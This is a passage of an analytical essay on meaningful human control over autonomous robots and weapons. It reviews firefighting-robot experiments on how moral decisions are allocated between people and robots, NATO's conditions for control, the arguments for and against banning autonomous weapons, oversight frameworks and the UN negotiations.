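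To develop the method, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, held an online discussion with five experts on meaningful human control. The experts came from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, and none took part as a firefighter. Most of them saw value in the "cascade approach", which turns the philosophers' tracing condition into four questions:

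1. How much operational control is there?
2. How involved is the person?
3. How well can the person understand the machine and work with it?
4. How well does the person understand their moral responsibility for it?

A low score on one question limits the score on all the later ones, so the final score is only as high as the weakest answer. An operator who fully accepts responsibility still scores badly if they do not know what the robot is doing.

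Verhagen and colleagues suggest adding objective tests. Researchers can pause a simulation at random and ask the operator what is happening and what the robot will do next. They can also count "misses", cases where the robot wrongly keeps a moral decision for itself and the operator does not step in. Two of the experts thought misses mattered much more than unnecessary interventions.

The experts also warned against judging control by a single outcome, because someone in full control can still make a bad decision. If an operator falls short because of too much information, the designers should change the robot, but if the cause is inexperience, more training might be enough. The experts rejected a pass mark and said designers should aim for the highest possible score. That is sensible for improving a robot, but it would not help a defence ministry decide whether a weapon is under enough control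 to use.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, then used a version of this method with 72 people. Each participant supervised two simulated robots, one after the other, as they searched offices for victims of a fire. The robots predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on a survey of 54 people. When the question was whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula was:

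*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

*M* is moral sensitivity and *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire; otherwise each is 0. With 40 minutes left, a dangerous temperature and a victim far from the source, the result is 6.47 − 2.00, or 4.47.

The less autonomous robot gave the person every decision that scored above 3.5, so it would hand over this one. The more autonomous robot handed over only those above 5.0 and would make this decision itself. In the survey, people had started to feel uncomfortable with a machine deciding once the score reached about 4.2. The less autonomous robot gave people 71 per cent of the decisions, compared with 19 per cent for the other. Participants could always take a decision back or return it to the robot.

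The researchers also divided participants into three groups. All of them saw the predicted sensitivity. One group received no further explanation, another saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the prediction, and the third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The results were as follows, with effect sizes for the statistically significant differences:

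| Measure | Less autonomous robot | Explaining consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Higher (0.26) | No significant effect |
| Trust in the robot's morality | Higher (0.36) | No significant effect |
| Trust in its competence | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Agreement that people reported | Higher (0.33) | No significant effect |
| Share of the robot's allocations that people left unchanged | Higher (0.63) | Lower (0.34, across all three groups) |

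Control scores were slightly higher with the less autonomous robot, averaging about 51 out of 100 compared with 47 for the other. Some of that difference probably came from the scoring method, because participants lost points if they failed to take over sensitive decisions that the more autonomous robot had kept, while the less autonomous robot handed those decisions over automatically. The automatic handover is an advantage, but it does not show that people became better at supervising.

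Participants supervised the more autonomous robot rather poorly. When it kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, they took over only 27 per cent of the time on average. Only 38 of the 72 noticed a difference between the robots, although one gave them almost four times as large a share of the decisions as the other. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer to be more involved, but their direct evidence on preference comes from those 38. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, which is less than a third of all participants.

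Explaining the consequences made people take back more decisions, and with the more autonomous robot this effect grew as the decisions became more sensitive. Some participants said they took over because a machine should not make such decisions. This is encouraging, but the link between the type of explanation and people's behaviour was weak (a Cramér's V of 0.086, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one).

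The explanations did not significantly raise the control score. The authors suggest that taking over more often also made the task more demanding, which may have reduced people's sense of control. The explanations also did not significantly change how many victims people rescued, but most participants rescued everyone anyway, so the task was a poor test of whether taking over led to better decisions.

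### From simulated emergencies to combat

The researchers are cautious about applying their results elsewhere. Van den Bosch and colleagues say their findings may not hold even in real hospitals, since their participants were educated volunteers without medical training. In their 2024 paper, Verhagen and colleagues question how well their scoring method would work in other settings, although they expect the interviews and some of the objective tests to be useful more widely. The 2025 firefighting experiment drew its participants, most of them under 35, from the university and the researchers' personal contacts. The researchers argue that high stakes and time pressure make the experiment relevant beyond firefighting, but they also call for tests in other fields.

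Combat differs from both simulations in ways that probably make control harder. Enemies can disguise themselves as civilians or jam a robot's radio link. The researchers also wrote the explanations of consequences by hand before the experiment, using what they knew about the task. This would be harder for a military designer, because the consequences often depend on what the enemy does next. The participants were deciding whom to rescue, and the point at which people become uncomfortable with a firefighting robot gives little guidance for a soldier who may be deciding whom to kill.

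So the effect sizes and the 4.2 threshold should not be applied to weapons, but the problems with supervision are more likely to carry over. Health professionals deferred to bad authority while feeling in control, and had no time for explanations. Almost half the participants in the firefighting experiment overlooked a large change in the robot's autonomy. Military training might reduce these problems, but the stress of combat could easily make them worse.

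Verhagen also designed a navigation system for firefighting robots, which proposes destinations, explains them and drives there by itself. It brings the research closer to real equipment, but mainly deals with finding a way through a building rather than dividing moral decisions. None of these studies tested soldiers under different team design patterns. A more convincing test would give soldiers the same mission under several patterns, with an opponent trying to fool the machine.

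## NATO research and the dispute over autonomous weapons

In the conclusions of HFM-377, a symposium on information warfare, NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) also called for robust ways to measure meaningful human control and more research on how people and AI interact. HFM stands for Human Factors and Medicine, the panel that organises NATO's research on the subject.

The clearest link between this research and the 2023 chapter is Jurriaan van Diggelen, the chapter's first author. UNIDIR's *Speakers' biographies* (2023) describe him as chair of several NATO groups on human control of AI-based systems. Those groups reach their conclusions collectively, so their reports are not evidence of Neerincx's own views.

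### Six conditions for control

A small exploratory team of researchers from TNO, NASA and institutes in Britain, Germany, Sweden and the United States started the NATO work, as van Diggelen reported in *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (2019). The team came up with six conditions for control, which Boardman and Butcher set out. Boardman and McNeish explain the conditions in a later paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which Neerincx did not co-write.

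Boardman and Butcher saw two reasons for wanting control. "Meaningful" control helps armed forces meet their ethical and legal obligations, and "effective" control helps the system perform well. The two often require the same things, such as a commander being able to stop a drone from searching the wrong village. But they can conflict, for example when asking an officer to approve each step makes a defence too slow to work.

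The conditions apply not only to weapons but also to software that only gives advice. Suppose a military staff uses AI to propose routes for a supply convoy through a contested city. A bad route could get soldiers or residents killed. The first two columns below give the conditions, and the third applies them to this example.

| Condition | What the person needs | How the route software could fall short |
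|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Access to all the available courses of action | It shows three routes and leaves out a slower, safer one |
| Ability to affect the system | Ways to change its behaviour during use or set limits beforehand | The planner cannot tell it to avoid a hospital |
| Time | Long enough to understand the information and step in | The commander wants an answer in two minutes because the software needs two seconds |
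| Understanding of the situation | An accurate enough picture to make an informed choice | The only map comes from the software and is out of date |
| Understanding of the system | Knowledge of where its information comes from, how good it is and why it recommends something | It ranks a route first without giving a reason |
| Ability to predict | A good idea of how it will behave in different circumstances | Nobody knows what it will recommend if a bridge collapses |

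The planner can always reject the software's advice but may still lack meaningful control. Someone who sees only three routes cannot choose a fourth, and the health professionals in the triage experiment followed advice they could have rejected. Delegates at the UN talks call the general problem "nominal human control", which means that a person is part of the system because a policy requires it but has too little time, knowledge or power to affect what happens.

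The 2023 chapter's definition is harder to satisfy here. Choosing a route affects people's safety, so it is a moral decision, and software that leaves out the safest route has already influenced the outcome. Taken strictly, the definition would require people to decide how the software narrows down the options, as well as which remaining option to use.

### What the NATO report adds

The exploratory team led to a larger research group, HFM-330, which worked for four years. Under the group's working description, people have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not.

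The NATO description is much looser than the definition that Neerincx and his co-authors gave. They require people to make every moral decision, while the NATO group requires only that people can influence the system. The drone that uses its own model of morality to set its altitude could meet the NATO description if an operator understands what it is doing and has time to order it higher. It would still fail the chapter's definition, because the machine makes the decision unless someone steps in. The NATO description also leaves morality out, so a commander who wants to do something unlawful and has a machine that does it reliably has plenty of control in this sense.

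The looser description is probably more useful to an engineer. Its conditions can be met to different degrees, so the engineer can compare two designs and say which gives the operator more time or a better understanding of the situation. But it does not define how much is enough, whereas the chapter does set a threshold, though an imprecise one.

The group's final report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, appeared in December 2025, and NATO announced it on 14 January 2026. It has much in common with the chapter. The group distinguishes real-time from prior control, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. One scenario involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel, where an operator may well lose the radio link and have to rely on instructions given beforehand. By contrast, the soldiers in the Dutch study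 worked only with unarmed robots.

The report also updates the chapter's classification of AI with a category for generative AI, which includes the general-purpose language models that were hard to place in the older scheme.

The group identified 17 possible methods for keeping control, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a trade publication that summarised NATO's press release, the group stresses that no single solution works everywhere and wants the people affected to take part from the early stages of design. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes the "holistic bowtie model" that connects the methods. It links teams of people and machines to organisations, to societies and finally to systems as large as Earth and space. It is unclear how a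 commander would use the last of these, but the organisational level is clearly important, because even a well-designed drone is little use if its operators have not learned to fly it.

According to Boardman and McNeish, to address human control throughout a system's life, an armed force would have to ask for it when ordering the system, choose suitable training data, test the system, train its users and give them rules for using it. The force would also have to reassess the system after connecting it to others, since the combination may behave in unexpected ways, and encourage people to report mistakes and losses of control.

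They recommend all this partly because watching a machine in real time often doesn't work. The 2023 chapter gives reasons such as a jammed radio link, and Boardman and McNeish add that the system or its information may be too complicated for a person to process. They suggest that prior control may be the only option in such cases. This makes sense for a lost radio link, because the planner can understand the mission before the link fails. It is much less convincing for complexity, because if nobody can understand what a system is doing while it does it, people are unlikely to have predicted it beforehand.

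### The case for a ban

Many campaigners doubt that better design and training will be enough. As van Diggelen presented their argument in 2019, people should control each individual attack, not just the operation as a whole, and only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. The best reason for a ban is probably that any weaker rule leaves armed forces to judge their own compliance, and they will want to relax the rule whenever an enemy is faster.

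More than 3,000 AI experts signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They worried mainly about an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and common once a major power began to build them. The signatories expected the weapons to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, and thought them well suited to assassinations and ethnic killing. By this reasoning, even a country that kept its own weapons under excellent control would do harm by developing them, because others would copy the technology without the control.

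*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020), a review that Neerincx did not co-write, describes three other concerns. Machines may be unable to follow the laws of war, nobody may be responsible when they break them, and being killed by a machine may violate a person's dignity. The first is partly a technical problem that better machines would reduce. They would not resolve the dignity argument, which is that a machine wrongs the person it kills even when it picks a lawful target, because nobody has considered whether that particular person should die.

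The danger may already be real. A 2021 UN report suggested that a drone used in Libya's civil war may have chosen its targets entirely by itself.

### The chapter's reply

Neerincx and his co-authors agree with much of this. They want people to make the moral decisions, and they describe their design work as a supplement to regulation. But van Diggelen and colleagues object to a general ban on weapons that are not under meaningful human control. They argue that states could interpret the ban differently because human involvement takes many forms and depends on the situation. An unclear ban could also put "irresponsible restrictions" on the armed forces of countries that accepted it, while an enemy that ignored it would face no such limits.

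In one of van Diggelen's 2019 scenarios, the crew of a warship notices several small vessels approaching. Some are probably fishing boats, one is moving fast and is probably an attack craft, and there may also be a drone. The crew has little time and too much information, and the enemy may be trying to deceive it. The crew may not stop every attacker if a person has to approve each shot, but if the ship fires by itself, it may sink a fishing boat.

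So a ban has a real drawback, but the scenario doesn't show that the drawback is serious enough to reject a ban. That depends on how often crews face attacks that they could survive only with autonomous weapons, and how often those weapons would kill the wrong people. The chapter gives no estimate of either. The argument about military disadvantage also does little to answer the dignity objection. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill will expect a ban to have military drawbacks, as the ban on poison gas does.

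The chapter describes control as emerging from the interactions between people and technology over time, which suggests a further problem for a ban. A drone that is under control with a well-trained crew over an empty sea could be out of control with a tired crew over a town, and an inspector could not tell the difference by taking the drone apart. Inspectors looking for chemical weapons can at least test for a substance, but a weapon's software may let its users switch it from asking permission to fire to firing on its own.

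### Does the same problem affect design?

The difficulty of verifying control is a good argument against a simple ban, but it also means that designers would struggle to know whether they had achieved it. Their own measures of control have serious weaknesses, and the experts who discussed the firefighting robots refused to set a pass mark.

Designers have some advantages over treaty inspectors. They can watch the crew at work, repeat a mission under different conditions and read the system's logs. The navy that employs them usually wants them to find faults, while an inspector may face a government that has something to hide. A designer who only wants to improve a system also doesn't need a precise threshold, just evidence that the new version gives the operator a better understanding of the situation than the old one.

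That defence stops working when the navy has to decide whether to use the weapon, which it can't do without deciding how much control is enough. If experts can agree on a standard for that decision, states could try to write the same standard into a treaty. Otherwise, a navy's promise to use only weapons under meaningful human control is as open to interpretation as the ban would be. Vagueness therefore can't be a decisive objection to the ban unless it is also a serious objection to the promise.

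States could also ban some weapons without measuring control. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects are too unpredictable, and restricting the rest. The chapter's objection is much weaker against such a ban, because whether a weapon targets people or missiles is a more definite question than whether its operator has enough situation awareness. Inspectors would still struggle to verify what a weapon's software does.

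### Matching control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest another way to deal with context, by writing it into the rules. They distinguish several levels of control. At the highest, a person chooses the target and starts the attack. At lower levels, a person approves a target the machine has chosen, or has a limited time to veto it. At the lowest, the machine does everything alone. Internationally agreed rules would set the level according to what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. A high level would be the default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions, such as defensive systems that fire only at incoming objects.

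This answers the complaint in the chapter about interpretation fairly well, because states would settle the difficult cases in advance instead of leaving each one to a navy's experts. States could exempt a gun such as Goalkeeper in open water without also exempting an armed drone in a city. The main obstacle is political, since states that can't agree on a definition of control may not agree on a list of exceptions either.

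The levels also describe what a person is allowed to do, which may differ from what they can do. An officer who approves forty targets an hour has the authority to refuse each one, but probably knows little about any of them. The rules would work better if they included something like the six NATO conditions, so that approval counted only when the officer had enough time and information. That would bring back part of the verification problem, but only for weapons the rules already allow.

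### Oversight instead of control

In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024), at TU Delft, doubts that meaningful human control is a sufficient requirement and looks beyond it to oversight. Verdiesen developed the framework behind this argument with Dignum and Santoni de Sio, one of the two philosophers who proposed tracking and tracing. Neerincx did not co-write the framework.

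The framework has three layers: the technology, the people and organisations that use it, and its governance. Each layer applies before, during and after deployment, so people can influence the outcome at nine points. Boardman and McNeish consider it perhaps the most comprehensive existing framework, and give examples for NATO countries. Before deployment, lawyers review whether a new weapon is legal, as required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group is named. During a mission, commanders get legal advice and someone records who is responsible for the AI's effects. Afterwards, the armed forces investigate serious incidents, revise their training and share information with the public.

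The 2023 chapter concentrates on decisions before and during a mission. The most important difference in the oversight framework is its last stage, which gives particular people jobs to do afterwards. If the surveillance drone films civilians from too low an altitude, an investigation could lead the planners to change their rule before the next flight.

Oversight is also easier to achieve than control, which is a reason to be careful about relying on it. A country could review its weapons, keep good records and investigate every accident, and still launch a weapon that nobody could stop. An investigation cannot help the people the weapon has already killed. Oversight is therefore a valuable addition to control, but a poor replacement for it in a weapon that may kill people.

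### The talks at the UN

Governments have discussed these questions for years in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish reported around 2024 that states had still not agreed on a definition of human control. Some states also shared legal scholar Kwik's concern that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous to be useful in law.

The terminology itself reflects the disagreement. Boardman and McNeish list five adjectives in use, including "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient", and nine nouns, including "control", "judgment" and "involvement", which makes 45 possible phrases. The choice between them can matter a lot. American policy, for example, requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but a commander could exercise good judgment in launching a weapon and have no control over it a minute later.

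The British government opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". But it prefers to develop norms and positive obligations that show how armed forces can use autonomy lawfully. Like the 2023 chapter, this position emphasises context, and it has the same weakness, because a government that decides for itself what is appropriate in each context can describe almost any weapon as acceptable.

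The UN group works by consensus, so one state can block a definition that all the others accept. In 2023 states asked it to draft the elements of an agreement, but left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. That gives governments a reason to support vague language, because each can sign it and interpret it as allowing its own weapons.

The Dutch government has also tried a broader forum, the first global summit on responsible military AI, which brought more than 1,000 people to The Hague in February 2023, including ministers, researchers, campaigners and company leaders. TNO's *First global summit on AI in the military domain* (2023) introduced a position paper on putting meaningful human control into practice. It is a short opinion piece and represents the institute, not Neerincx personally. TNO proposes a "socio-technological feedback loop" that works at several levels, and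 wants AI's goals and behaviour to match the values of the people involved at each level.

An armed force could start using such a loop without waiting for a treaty, and could correct a system as its effects became clear. But the organisation that uses the weapon would also decide whether it needs correcting. Campaigners want outside rules because they do not trust armed forces to make that judgement alone.
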